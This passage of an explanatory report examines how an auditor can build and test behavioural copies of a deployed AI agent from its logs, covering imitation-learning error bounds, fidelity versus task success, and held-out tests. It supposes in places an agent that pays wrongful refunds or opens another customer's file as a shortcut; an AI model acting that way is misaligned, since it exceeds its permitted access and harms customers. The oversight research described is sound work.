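2. Let the copy act, and note every situation it reaches.
3. Ask the original what it would do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the training data, train a new copy on everything collected so far, and return to step 2.

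After several rounds, the auditor keeps the copy that does best on validation. In early rounds, the original agent may take some of the actions so that a poor copy doesn't spend all its time in situations a better one would never reach.

DAgger makes the copy accurate in the situations its own actions lead to, but this helps less when mistakes can't be corrected. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the original takes over right afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds of DAgger, the extra cost is at most about uTε, where ε is now the best error rate achievable on the situations collected. If the original can recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows in proportion to T, but if mistakes are permanent, u can be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic again.

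An auditor with only logs can't carry out step 3, which requires query access to the original agent. The refund auditor would have to give the original a conversation in which an agent had skipped the lookup, and see what the original did next.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They distilled neural networks trained by reinforcement learning into roughly 40,000 simpler policies, including decision trees, linear formulas and small networks. About 35,000 of these were for classic control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games. On the control and robot tasks, cloning trained them less efficiently than DAgger. The best method almost always matched the original's score on the classic control tasks, but on average fell short on the robots and Atari games.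 These scores measure task performance, so they don't directly show which method gives an auditor the more faithful copy. Kohler and colleagues think DAgger probably does better because it trains on situations the student reaches, which would matter for fidelity too.

### When the length of the task stops mattering

For more than a decade, the quadratic bound was the standard argument against plain cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the dependence on length can disappear if the copy is trained with the log-probability objective used in this report's refund example. Their result needs these assumptions:

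- The class of policies that the copier searches contains the original's policy exactly.
- The log holds n complete, independent episodes of the original at work, including everything on which its actions depend.
- Training finds the policy in the class with the highest total log-probability, or comes very close.
- The total reward for an episode lies between 0 and some number R that doesn't grow with the episode's length.
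- The number of policies in the class, |Π|, doesn't grow with the episode's length in a way that matters. This is usually true if the copy uses the same parameters at every step, as neural networks normally do.

If the original is also deterministic, then with probability at least 1 − δ the copy's expected total reward falls short of the original's by no more than

8R ln(2|Π|/δ) / n.

The number of steps doesn't appear. The older analysis of cloning has an extra factor of T.

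The proof treats each episode as a unit. Let p be the chance that the copy disagrees with the original at least once when it follows the original through an episode. The chance that it departs from the original's choices at least once when it acts alone is also p, because both have faced the same situations up to the first disagreement. An episode with no disagreement earns the same reward, and one with a disagreement loses at most R, so the average loss is at most Rp. The training objective sums log-probabilities over each episode, so it fits the probability of whole episodes, and p shrinks in proportion to 1/n regardless of episode length.

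The copy with a 1% error rate is still not safe, because over 100 steps it has a 63% chance of at least one disagreement. Under the assumptions, though, a copy trained on enough episodes will have a lower error rate. To keep p at 1% over 100 steps, it can err on only about one step in 10,000.

An auditor can satisfy the assumption about rewards by measuring how often an event occurs. If an episode gets a reward of 1 when it contains an unjustified payment and 0 otherwise, R is 1 at any length. With 50,000 transcripts, a class of a million policies and δ = 5%, the original makes such payments in at most 0.28 percentage points more episodes than the copy does. Rewarding episodes without such a payment gives the same limit in the other direction. This guarantee is useful for common behaviours but far too coarse for one that occurs in one episode in 100,000. A class of a million policies is also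 unrealistically small. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters can take 2 to the power of 16 billion forms, and for a class of that size the formula gives a limit of over a million, even though the gap can't exceed 1. For real language models, the theorem explains why cloning need not get worse with length, but this version of it can't be used to certify a particular copy.

Most language-model agents choose their words partly at random, so the deterministic result doesn't cover them. For random policies, Foster and colleagues prove a weaker bound that shrinks as 1/√n but still doesn't depend on length if R is fixed. If every step can earn up to one point, R equals T, and the number of episodes needed can grow with T² in the worst case. Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the class, even questioning the original can't improve on these results in general,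 though they expect it to help in practice.

Foster and colleagues' experiments mostly agree with the theory. They cloned a simulated walking robot and an Atari player over 50 to 500 steps, and the gap in normalised reward did not grow noticeably with length. In the Atari game it shrank slightly. But they gave each copy the same network architecture as its original, which ensured that the copy could represent the original's policy. In a third test, a small language model had to close a series of brackets in the right order, and the copies did get worse as the sequences grew. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task, which needs a more complex policy when there are more brackets to track. In support, they report that a rough measure of the complexity of the original's network also rose with length.

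### When no available copy can match the original

The refund auditor can't assume that the class contains the original. The auditor may not know which model the agent runs on, may only be able to afford a smaller one, and may lack inputs such as the standing instructions about premium members.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, measure the difference between two policies by the squared Hellinger distance between their distributions over whole episodes, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they don't overlap. Suppose the best policy in the class is at distance d from the original. Even with unlimited data, cloning with the log-probability objective can miss that policy and choose one whose distance from the original is on the order of T × d.

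A made-up example shows how. Suppose the original is deterministic, each conversation has 100 steps, and the auditor's model can take only two forms. Copy A matches the original perfectly except in one conversation in 1,000, where it gives each recorded action a probability of only 1/1,000. Copy B gives every recorded action a probability of 99.5%. The average log-probability penalty per conversation is

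A: 0.001 × 100 × ln 1,000 ≈ 0.69

B: 100 × −ln 0.995 ≈ 0.50

Training selects B because its penalty is lower, even though B departs from the original in 39% of conversations and A does so in about 0.1%. The objective penalizes A heavily for its rare, confident failures, but penalizes B very little for small errors that build up over a conversation.

Rohatgi and colleagues show that a better objective could solve the problem in principle. One method compares each candidate policy with every rival over whole episodes, and comes within a constant factor of the best policy in the class at any episode length, but the optimisation it requires is impractical for ordinary models. Any method that minimises a separate loss for each step, as standard training does, has a worst-case factor at least proportional to the episode length T. They also prove that, for one simple family of text-generating models,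 no efficient algorithm can bring the factor close to a constant, provided that a standard cryptographic assumption holds.

These are worst cases, and the proof of the general barrier uses a class whose best policy is already extremely close to the original (at a distance of 2⁻ᵀ). Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The results therefore don't show that a typical copy of a language-model agent gets T times worse. But an auditor still needs good reason to think that the copy's model could match the original before inferring from Foster and colleagues' theorem that length is harmless.

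### Actions on a continuous scale

Robots and vehicles usually choose from a continuous range of actions, such as steering angles. A copy can get very close to the correct angle but will almost never match it exactly. The chance of at least one disagreement per episode is therefore effectively 1, and Foster and colleagues' argument gives no useful limit.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a copy's error can grow exponentially with time even when the original is deterministic, its actions change smoothly with the situation, and the physical system is stable. Stable means that the effect of a small push dies away exponentially, whether or not the original is in control. They construct a family of such problems in which a copy can have a small error on recorded situations, but any simple copy does badly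 on at least one problem when it acts alone. Its error after T steps is then at least proportional to 1.05ᵀ times that small error, up to a ceiling set by how sharply the copy's actions can change. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. A copy is "simple" here if its average action changes smoothly and depends only on the current situation, and its only randomness is noise of the same kind everywhere.

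The proof uses two possible physical systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system steady but would destabilise the other, and the recordings don't contain enough information to tell which system they came from. Both systems are stable if left alone, so a copy that did nothing would be safe in either, but it would be a poor imitation. A copy that imitates the recordings well makes one of the two systems unstable, and its small errors then grow at every step.

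In a simulation built on this construction, an ordinary cloned network strayed further and further in a direction in which the expert never moves. Sending random commands, or none at all, gave larger errors at first, but those errors didn't build up, and both ended with smaller errors than every learned policy. Diffusion policies, which can represent complicated distributions over actions, strayed less than the ordinary network, and committing to four or eight actions at a time reduced the error further.

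Simchowitz and colleagues identify several exceptions to their result. A copy that is not simple in their sense can escape it, and plain cloning works if the recordings are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. Knowing the physics of the system also helps, because the copier can rule out policies that would destabilise it. But if the system itself may be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case. An auditor of a drone or a car should therefore be more cautious about long simulated runs than an auditor of a chatbot, whose actions are sequences of discrete tokens.

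### Language-model agents in 2026

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, measured this kind of drift in agents that fix software. The original was a 30-billion-parameter coding model, and the copies had 4 or 8 billion parameters. They let the smaller copy work on 100 tasks and measured the reverse KL divergence between its next-token probabilities and the original's in the situations the copy itself had reached. This divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

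Cloning first reduced the divergence from about 0.27 to 0.10, but further training on the original's runs raised it to about 0.126. A copy trained with DAgger stayed near 0.10. Overfitting might explain part of the rise, but the pattern is what compounding error would produce, since more training on situations the original encountered stopped making the copy more faithful in the situations it reached itself. DAgger also improved task performance. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the 4-billion-parameter copy solved 27.3% of tasks with DAgger and 22.9% with cloning, and the 8-billion-parameter copy solved 29.8% with DAgger and 23.4% with cloning.

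Li and colleagues trained their clones only on runs in which the original's fix passed the tests, which removes many of the situations that follow a mistake. An auditor should keep the failed runs, because they show what the original does once something has gone wrong.

A related method can also avoid asking the original about every step. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), the student starts a task, and at a random turn the expert takes over without being told that another model did the earlier work. The student then learns from how the expert continues. This still requires running the original from a situation it didn't create.

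*PivotOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether language-model agents recover from their mistakes in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household jobs such as heating an egg. After every action, a program that can see the full state of the game calculates the shortest route to success. An action counts as a pivotal mistake if it makes that route longer or the task impossible. Across three models of 8 to 235 billion parameters, 59% of failed runs contained at least one pivotal mistake. The first typically came between turns 8 and 12 out of 30, and the agents then spent another 18 to 21 turns on average without recovering.

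He and colleagues replayed 72 failed runs of the smallest model from the point of the first pivotal mistake. Left alone, the model succeeded 8% of the time. When they replaced the mistake with the right action, it succeeded 59% of the time. When they let the mistake stand but supplied the right action on the next two turns, it succeeded 58% of the time. Most of these mistakes could therefore be repaired within two turns, but the model rarely repaired them on its own.

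These agents weren't copies of a deployed original, so the experiment doesn't measure fidelity, but it does show why a small u isn't enough for a cloned agent. The number u describes how well the *original* would recover from a mistake, and a copy can recover equally well only if it has learned how. A failed run is also harder to interpret, because if the original flounders after a mistake, a faithful copy should too. The copy is misleading when it makes the initial mistake more often than the original does, or when the original would have recovered.

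### What an auditor would have to check

For a long run, the share of whole conversations in which the copy agrees with the original at every step is a better measure than per-step accuracy. An auditor can calculate this share from transcripts set aside before training. If the original is deterministic, Foster and colleagues' symmetry argument shows that the share estimates how often the copy would stay with the original when acting alone, as long as the copy's test customers behave like the real ones. If the original acts partly at random, this measure is too strict, because two runs of the original would also disagree with each other.

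The auditor also needs to know which mistakes are permanent. Asking for the wrong document can be fixed with an extra message or two, but a payment may be impossible to reverse. For mistakes that can be undone, the transcripts should contain enough cases that show how the original responded to similar problems. If there are only a handful, the copy's behaviour after a mistake comes mostly from its base model.

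It is harder to establish whether the copy's model can match the original. If a larger model, or one given more of the recorded inputs, keeps predicting the held-out transcripts better, the smaller one was probably inadequate. But if the improvement stops, the model may still be unable to match the original. When Tan and colleagues predicted COMPAS scores, their error also stopped falling, probably because their data lacked important inputs. Randomness in an agent's choices can have the same effect.

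Finally, the auditor should check how many steps the question requires. Over five steps, a copy with a 1% error rate has only a 5% chance of making at least one error. If the auditor starts from a recorded conversation right before the decision, a what-if question about a missing receipt needs just one action from the copy. The answer may still be wrong, because the altered conversation isn't in the log either, but the copy's earlier mistakes can't be the cause.

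## Where do imitation accuracy and task performance come apart?

An auditor can judge a copy by how well it predicts the original's recorded actions or by how well it does the original's job. A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on the other, because a copy can predict well but do the job badly, or do the job as well as the original while acting differently. It can also outperform the original by not repeating some of its mistakes.

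### Good predictions, bad performance

Shcherba, Abel and colleagues (2026), in *Estimate, Don't Imitate*, cloned the controllers of five simulated robots. In the AllegroCube task, a robot hand with 16 joints turns a cube to a target position. The original controller always takes the same action in the same state. When the researchers reran it on the recorded states, it reproduced the recorded actions to within rounding error. A perfect copy is therefore possible, and the clones received all the information such a copy would need.

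Shcherba and colleagues took the training data from 10,000 episodes per task and left out the failed ones. They tried plain networks from about a fifth to four times the size of the original, and a more elaborate network that builds up its action in several passes. The table gives the success rate of the best clone for each task.

| Task | Original | Best clone, standard training | Best clone, three times the training |
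|---|---|---|---|
| PandaSphere (move a ball) | 96.2% | 85.0% | 93.3% |
| PandaCube (push a cube) | 99.0% | 80.7% | 88.1% |
| TraySpiral (tilt a tray with a maze) | 96.8% | 23.6% | 83.2% |
| TrayPlate (tilt an open tray) | 84.6% | 4.4% | 36.5% |
| AllegroCube (turn a cube in the hand) | 82.6% | 1.5% | 7.0% |

Longer training helped on every task, but on AllegroCube no clone succeeded more than 7.0% of the time. An auditor who ran the best of these clones would conclude that the original nearly always fails, even though it succeeds more than 80% of the time.

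The original isn't that fragile, since it still succeeded 79% of the time when Shcherba and colleagues left it unchanged and gave it estimates of the cube's position from camera images. They suggest that the recordings contain few examples of the original recovering from trouble, so a clone's errors compound. They acknowledge that success rates alone can't establish the cause, and they don't report how accurately the clones predicted the recorded actions. The result therefore shows that a copy can fail even when a perfect copy is possible, but not that these copies predicted the original's actions well.

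Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, measured both imitation accuracy and task performance. They wrote scripts that move a simulated robot arm roughly as a person would, and they generated new recordings throughout training so that the copies never ran short of data. They trained four copies on the same inputs, changing only the scale of the numbers, for example by multiplying the position coordinates by 10. The four copies had almost identical prediction errors, but their success rates differed substantially.

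Park and Levine also computed the script's actions in the situations the copies had reached. The copies' errors in those situations correlated more closely with task success than their errors on recordings did. An auditor can't make this comparison from logs alone, because it requires running the original agent.

A copy with lower prediction error can even be worse at the task. In two tasks with a fixed set of recordings, the copies' loss on held-out data rose steadily during training, while their success rate generally held steady or rose. An auditor who stopped training at the lowest held-out loss, which is common practice, would have chosen a much less successful copy. Copies that could see the previous 24 states also predicted the script's actions better than copies that saw only the current one, yet they sometimes did worse at the task. De Haan and colleagues had found the same with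 far less data. But Park and Levine mainly measured success, and a copy can succeed more often without being more faithful to the original.

Models that imitate a driver equally accurately can differ widely in how well they drive. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 models in a simulator to copy the steering of an automated driver. They compared each model's steering error on recorded drives with the share of trips it completed in an unfamiliar town. Among the half of the models with the lowest errors, the correlation between error and trip completion had a magnitude of only 0.39, on a scale from 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). Two models had the same mean squared error in that town, 0.0066, but one completed 4% of its trips and the other 56%.

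Codevilla and colleagues examined another pair of models with similar average errors. One crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most of its trips. A turn takes up only a few frames of a recording, so a badly wrong turn hardly changes the average error.

The correlation rose to 0.77 when the test recordings included images from two side cameras, pointing 30 degrees left and right. These images resemble what a car would see after drifting off course, so they test how a model would recover. The refund auditor's only similar data are conversations in which the original agent went off course.

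Codevilla and colleagues also found two measures of steering error that correlated better with success, at 0.65 and 0.64, without side cameras. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) compared 82 models on longer and more complex routes, using a driving score that combines the distance completed with penalties for infractions. The two measures correlated less well with this score, at 0.22 and 0.56. A new measure, which gives more weight to situations where the model is uncertain, reached 0.69.

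These studies all measure how well a copy performs, but an auditor wants to know whether it gets the same results as the original, good or bad. Diels and Kazmi (2020), in *Behaviourally Cloning River Raid Agents*, tested this with River Raid, a 1982 video game in which the player flies an aircraft and shoots at enemies. They recorded 2,571 games by an agent trained with reinforcement learning and trained 11 clones on between 1 and 2,000 of them. They compared each clone with the original on its choice of actions in 115 situations and on its scores and survival times over 100 new games.

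The L1 distance between two sets of action probabilities adds up their differences and runs from 0 (identical) to 2 (no overlap). The average distance from the original agent was 0.72 for the clone trained on 10 games and 0.45 for the clone trained on 2,000. On scores and survival times, however, the 10-game clone was the closest to the original of all 11 clones. A statistical test found no clear difference between its results and the original's (p = 0.267), but suggested a real difference for the 2,000-game clone (p = 0.016).

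This evidence is weaker than it looks. Scores and survival times showed no clear trend as the training data grew, and Diels and Kazmi thought the 2,000-game clone played much like the original. If all 11 clones had been perfect and the tests independent, there would still have been about a 16% chance of at least one p-value that low. The 115 situations also came from a game played by a person, so the original may never have faced some of them. Still, the experiment shows that an auditor can't assume the clone that best matches the original's actions will also best match its results.

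### The same score from different actions

Diels and Kazmi also cloned a player that pressed buttons at random. The clone matched the original's actions poorly, with an average L1 distance of 1.05 between their action probabilities. Chance alone would have produced a distance of about 0.5, because each set of probabilities was estimated from 100 sampled actions. But the clone's scores and survival times did not differ significantly from the original's, although the p-value of 0.062 was close to the usual threshold.

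Many policies can have the same *return*, or expected total reward. An agent that crosses a 10-by-10 grid from one corner to the opposite one needs nine steps right and nine steps down, in any order. There are 48,620 such routes, and they all have the same return if each step subtracts one point. If the original agent takes all its steps right first and its copy takes all its steps down first, their routes share only the start and end squares.

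The difference in return between a copy π̂ and its original π can be written as

J(π̂) − J(π) = Σ E[Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)], summed over the steps t,

where sₜ and aₜ are the situations the copy reaches and the actions it takes there. V(s) is the reward still to come if the original takes over at s. Q(s, a) is the reward still to come if the copy takes action a first and the original takes over afterwards. The sum is zero if the copy departs from the original only where another action is equally good, as on the grid. It is also zero if the copy's gains in some situations cancel its losses in others. That happened with the refund copy that refused too many valid claims, never paid an invalid one, and still scored 8 out of 10.

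Some copying methods add to the problem by prioritising reward over agreement with the original agent. In *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chen and Tan (2023) criticise VIPER, a method that turns a neural network's policy into a decision tree. VIPER weights each situation by V(s) minus the lowest Q(s, a), which is the expected loss in reward from taking the worst action. If every action leads to the same reward, the weight is zero, and the tree can do anything there without penalty. For a refund agent rewarded only for settling claims correctly, such situations might include deciding whether to tell a customer about the right to appeal, which could matter a great deal to an auditor.

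Liu and colleagues' alternative, Fidelity-Induced Policy Extraction, subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the reward:

R = U − η(π(a | s) − π̂(a | s))².

U is the reward collected from that point on, and η sets the size of the penalty for disagreement. They tested the method on two battle tasks in the computer game StarCraft II, one with three units on each side and one with eight. They trained every copy from scratch ten times and averaged the results over 20 battles each time. "Agreement" in the table is the share of actions on which the copy matched the original.

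| Copy | Wins, 3 units | Agreement, 3 units | Wins, 8 units | Agreement, 8 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, DAgger | 77.2% | 71.7% | 22.8% | 76.7% |
| Decision tree, VIPER | 77.8% | 66.0% | 0.7% | 76.5% |
| Decision tree, fidelity penalty | 87.7% | 89.3% | 24.0% | 79.1% |
| Nearest neighbours, fidelity penalty | 94.4% | 92.3% | 64.3% | 77.4% |
| Support vector machine, fidelity penalty | 86.2% | 90.3% | 78.8% | 76.9% |

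With three units, the DAgger and VIPER trees won equally often, but VIPER's tree agreed with the original less. The fidelity penalty raised a tree's agreement to 89%, and that tree also won more battles. With eight units, agreement ranged only from 76.5% to 79.1%, while the share of battles won ranged from under 1% to almost 79%. The copies must have differed in which actions they got wrong or in how their errors combined over a battle, and a single agreement figure doesn't measure either.

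An auditor with only logs can't use this method as it stands, because it collects new battles in which the original and the copy share control, and its penalty requires the original's action probabilities. The method is also still a compromise between imitation and performance, because U rewards the copy for winning. If the original plays badly, an auditor wants a copy that plays just as badly, so they should leave U out.

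A copy can also do the job in a visibly different style. In *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*, Bratko (1997) describes a student who learned to balance a pole on a simulated cart by pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force. A program trained on two of the student's runs did the task well, but it switched direction almost as often as it could, about five times as often as the student, who usually pushed the same way for five to eight time steps. Bratko concluded that the program gave little insight into how the student did the task.

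Whether such differences matter depends on what the copy is for. *The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) scores robots that imitate a person's actions from a video. At the strictest of its four levels, the robot should reproduce the motion. At the next, it can take a different route as long as it leaves the objects in the same final state. Human judges score task completion and imitation quality separately. An auditor needs the same separation, and should decide beforehand which differences in route matter. The order in which an agent asks for a receipt and an order number may not matter, but it does matter if the agent opens another customer's file along the way.

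### Copies that outperform the original

Early researchers noticed that a clone sometimes did better than the person it copied, and called this the *clean-up effect*. According to Bratko, by 1997 they had seen it occasionally in every field they had tried, including pole balancing, flying, operating cranes and machining metal with electrical discharges. The term described the result whatever its cause, but one likely cause is that a copy can average away the person's occasional mistakes.

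The copy that best fits the ten refund records makes mistakes as often as the original only if it picks its actions at random, using the probabilities it learned. If the same trained copy always takes the most probable action instead, it pays everyone with a receipt and nobody without one. That follows the retailer's rule perfectly, so the copy scores 10 out of 10, while the original's expected score is 8.

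A language model's temperature setting covers the range between these two ways of choosing. At temperature T, the model raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the agent makes the decision in a single choice, lowering T from 1 to 0.5 turns a 25% chance of a wrongful refund into 10%, and a 1% chance into about 0.01%. A low temperature is often sensible in a product, but in a copy built for an audit it removes the rarest mistakes first.

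A copy with continuous actions can perform better or much worse than its original if it is trained to minimize squared error. The best prediction under that loss is the mean of the actions recorded in each situation. If a driver's steering wobbles around the right angle, a copy that predicts the mean will steer more steadily than the driver. But if the driver passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, the copy will steer straight into it.

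Simplifying a copy can also remove real behaviour. Bratko pruned the decision trees heavily to cope with irregularities in the student's runs. After pruning, one tree no longer used the cart's position or speed, because their influence on the student's pushes was too irregular, even though the task was to bring the cart to the middle of the track. Heavy simplification could remove an agent's occasional faults from a copy in the same way.

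Some recent methods aim for this kind of improvement. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that standard cloning trains a robot to imitate people's mistakes, and tries to infer what people meant to do from their noisy demonstrations. Shcherba and colleagues left failed episodes out of their clones' training data because copying failed actions makes the clones worse. None of their clones outperformed its original, but those originals always acted the same way in the same state, so there were no random mistakes for cloning to average out.

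If the copy follows the retailer's rule more often than the agent did in the transcripts, it probably fails to reproduce some of the mistakes the auditor is looking for, so its higher score is a warning sign. Sampling actions from the copy's full probability distribution avoids one cause of this, but it can't produce faults the copy never learned.

### Which audit findings would be wrong

Suppose the refund auditor wants to report how often the agent mishandles a claim, and the true rate is 2%. If the copy has an additional 1% chance of going off course at each of 20 steps, and never recovers, it will mishandle about 20% of claims, and most of the failures the auditor reports will be the copy's own. If the copy instead makes fewer random mistakes than the original, the reported rate will be too low. If the copy matches only the original's task performance, the auditor can rely only on its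 overall failure rate, and only for failures that the task score counts. The copy could open other customers' files far more or less often than the original and still get the same score.

Comparisons between groups of customers can be wrong even when the copy's overall failure rate matches the original's. Suppose half the claims are in English and half in Spanish, and the original handles 95% of the English claims and 75% of the Spanish ones correctly. A copy that handles 85% of each correctly has the same overall performance but lacks the original's 20-point gap. A copy can also introduce a gap. If 45,000 of the transcripts are in English and only 5,000 in Spanish, the copy may depart from the original's behavior more often in Spanish because it had fewer examples to learn from.

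A copy that always chooses the most probable action can hide or exaggerate differences between groups. If the original wrongly refuses 5% of valid claims from one group and 15% from another, and nothing else in the claims predicts which ones, the copy refuses none from either group and the gap disappears. If the rates are 40% and 60%, the copy refuses none of the first group's valid claims and all of the second's, so a 20-point gap becomes a 100-point gap. This happens even when the copy has learned the probabilities correctly.

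The riskiest conclusion to draw from a copy is that the original lacks a behaviour. A copy that departs from the original's behaviour during a conversation may never reach the stage where the original misbehaves. A copy that settles claims as well as the original may do so without a shortcut the original uses, such as looking through another customer's file. A copy that averages over the original's actions can lose its occasional mistakes, so the auditor may never see a fault that occurs in 1% of cases.

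A fault in the copy is more informative if the copy has learned the original's probabilities accurately and always takes the most probable action. Any fault it shows in a given situation is then the original's most likely response there, so an auditor should look for that fault in the transcripts first. But if the copy reached the situation through its own errors, the fault may be the copy's alone.

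## How can an auditor test a copy when only logs are available?

Counting how often a copy's action matches the recorded one can give a worse copy the higher score. Suppose an agent takes a safe action 90% of the time and a risky one 10% of the time, and nothing in the situation predicts which. A perfect copy samples its actions with the same probabilities, so it matches the original 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A copy that always takes the safe action matches 90% of the time, even though it would show an auditor no risk at all.

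No copy of this agent could match it more than 90% of the time, because agreement in any situation can't exceed the probability of the original's most common action. For the refund agent, the probabilities from the ten records give a ceiling of 0.6 × 5/6 + 0.4 × 3/4 = 80%, and a perfect copy that samples its actions reaches only about 68%. An auditor can therefore learn little from an agreement rate without knowing how random the original is.

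### Scoring the copy's probabilities

A better test applies the training objective to records the copy didn't train on. The result is the copy's held-out *log-likelihood*, the average log-probability it assigns to the recorded actions. The table compares three copies of the 90/10 agent.

| Copy | Probability of the risky action | Matches with the log | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10% | 82.0% | −0.325 |
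| Overconfident | 1% | 89.2% | −0.470 |
| Always safe | 0% | 90.0% | minus infinity |

Ranking the copies by log-probability reverses their ranking by matches. On average, no copy can score higher than the original's own probabilities would, and a copy's shortfall equals the KL divergence between the two policies. But the best possible score depends on how random the original is, which the auditor usually doesn't know. The auditor can therefore use log-probability to tell which of two copies is better, but not how close the better one is to the original.

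In *Agent Behavior Maps*, Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) used a related measure to compare language-model agents without running them in new episodes. They calculated the probability each agent assigned to the actions in a shared set of recorded episodes, then converted these probabilities into distances between agents. Across eight models, these distances ranked pairs of agents in roughly the same order as the directly measured divergence between their episodes. An auditor who lacks the original agent's probabilities can't measure its distance from a copy this way, but can measure how far apart several equally accurate copies are.

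For a language-model agent, the auditor should score decisions separately from wording. If one token in a 200-token reply determines whether the customer gets a refund, a score averaged over all tokens mostly measures how well the copy imitates the agent's style.

The copy's probabilities should also be *calibrated*, meaning that actions to which it gives a 10% chance should happen about 10% of the time. If the copy gave a refund a 10% chance in each of 2,000 held-out situations, the log should contain about 200 refunds, and anything from about 174 to 226 is consistent with chance. Calibration isn't enough by itself. The refund agent paid in six of the ten records, so a copy that gives every customer a 60% chance of a refund is calibrated overall, even though it ignores receipts. Its total log-probability is −6.73, lower than the best copy's −4.95.

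### Choosing which records to hold out

If the auditor holds out individual steps at random, the training set will contain other steps from the same conversations, and the copy can score well on the held-out steps by memorizing them. The auditor should at least hold out whole conversations. Three stricter splits each test something different.

Regular customers make similar requests in similar words, so the auditor can hold out all of some customers' conversations to test whether the copy can deal with customers who are not in its training data.

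The auditor can split the logs by date, training the copy on the earlier months and testing it on the later ones. If the copy does worse on the later months, either the customers' requests have changed or the provider has updated the agent. Routine requests that appear in both periods can help distinguish these causes. If the copy also does worse on those, the agent has probably changed.

Holding out a whole type of task is the closest an auditor can get to testing the copy on requests the log doesn't contain. Suppose the log has no refund claims for a dead relative, but has some from parents claiming for their children. The auditor can remove all the parents' claims, train a copy on the rest and check how well it predicts the original's decisions on the removed claims. Good results on several types give some reason to trust the copy on a type missing from the log, though the original may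 still treat bereavement as a special case.

The auditor should also keep some records out of every comparison until the end, because picking the copy with the best held-out score from fifty attempts partly selects for luck.

### Comparing the rate of the audited behaviour

An auditor looking for wrongful refunds should count them directly. The auditor cuts each held-out conversation just before the refund decision, lets the copy write the next reply, and counts the wrongful refunds in the copy's replies and in the recorded ones, using the same definition for both.

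OpenAI uses this method to forecast how a new model will behave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), its researchers removed the last answer from logged conversations, had the new model write a replacement, and counted misbehaviour. The study covered four models and about 1.3 million conversations, according to The Decoder. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction of the change right 92% of the time.

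The researchers separated two sources of error. They measured errors from the replay set-up, such as badly simulated tools, by having a model redo its own conversations and comparing its rate there with its rate in real use. They measured the effect of conversations that another model had begun by comparing the same model's answers in those conversations with its answers in its own. An auditor with only logs can't have the original redo its own conversations, so a gap between the copy's rate and the recorded rate could come from the copy or from the set-up. The test is also open-loop, so a matching rate doesn't show that the copy would keep behaving like the original once its own actions affected what happened next.

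The auditor should compare rates within each group of customers as well as overall. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) found that simple models built to imitate a classifier could be less faithful for some groups than for others, with accuracy gaps of up to 13.5%. Estimates are less precise for small groups. If the true rate is 2%, a sample of 10,000 conversations estimates it to within about 0.3 percentage points. With 500 conversations, the margin is about 1.2 points, so the auditor can't reliably distinguish a copy with a 2% rate from one with a 1% rate.

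### Testing whether two sets of outputs come from the same model

A rate covers only the behaviour that the auditor thought to count. *Two-sample tests* assess whether two sets of outputs could come from the same distribution. Researchers have developed them for language models mainly to check whether a company selling access to a model is running the one it advertises.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy. Let y and y′ be two outputs of the original for the same prompt, z and z′ two outputs of the copy, and k a measure of how similar two outputs are. The discrepancy is

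D = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)].

If k is 1 for identical actions and 0 otherwise, the formula corrects the misleading match rate. For the 90/10 agent, a perfect copy gets 0.82 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.82 = 0. The copy that is always safe gets 0.82 + 1 − 2 × 0.90 = 0.02, because its actions match each other more often than the original's do.

Exact matches are rare in longer texts, so Gao and colleagues counted the positions at which two texts have the same token. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 outputs per prompt, their test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical alteration in about three-quarters of trials. The alterations included watermarks and weights stored at lower precision. The test flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in 2024 as differing from the weights Meta had published.

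The test needs several outputs from the original for the same prompt, and a log usually has only one. An auditor can still rank copies by leaving out the term E[k(y, y′)], which is the same for every copy. Without that term, though, the auditor can't tell how far the best copy is from the original.

The *rank-based uniformity test* suits logs better because it needs only one output from the target for each prompt. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, compare that output with many from a reference model that the auditor can run. An auditor of logs would use the copy as the reference:

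1. Take a held-out situation and sample, say, 100 replies from the copy.
2. Score these replies and the recorded one by how unexpected their tokens are to the copy.
3. Note where the recorded reply ranks among the 100.
4. Repeat for many situations and check whether the ranks are spread evenly.

If the copy is perfect, the recorded reply is equally likely to fall at any rank. Too many unexpected recorded replies suggest the copy's behaviour is too narrow. But an even spread of ranks doesn't prove the copy is good. The copy that gives every customer a 60% chance of a refund passes when the auditor pools all customers, and fails only when customers with receipts are tested separately from those without.

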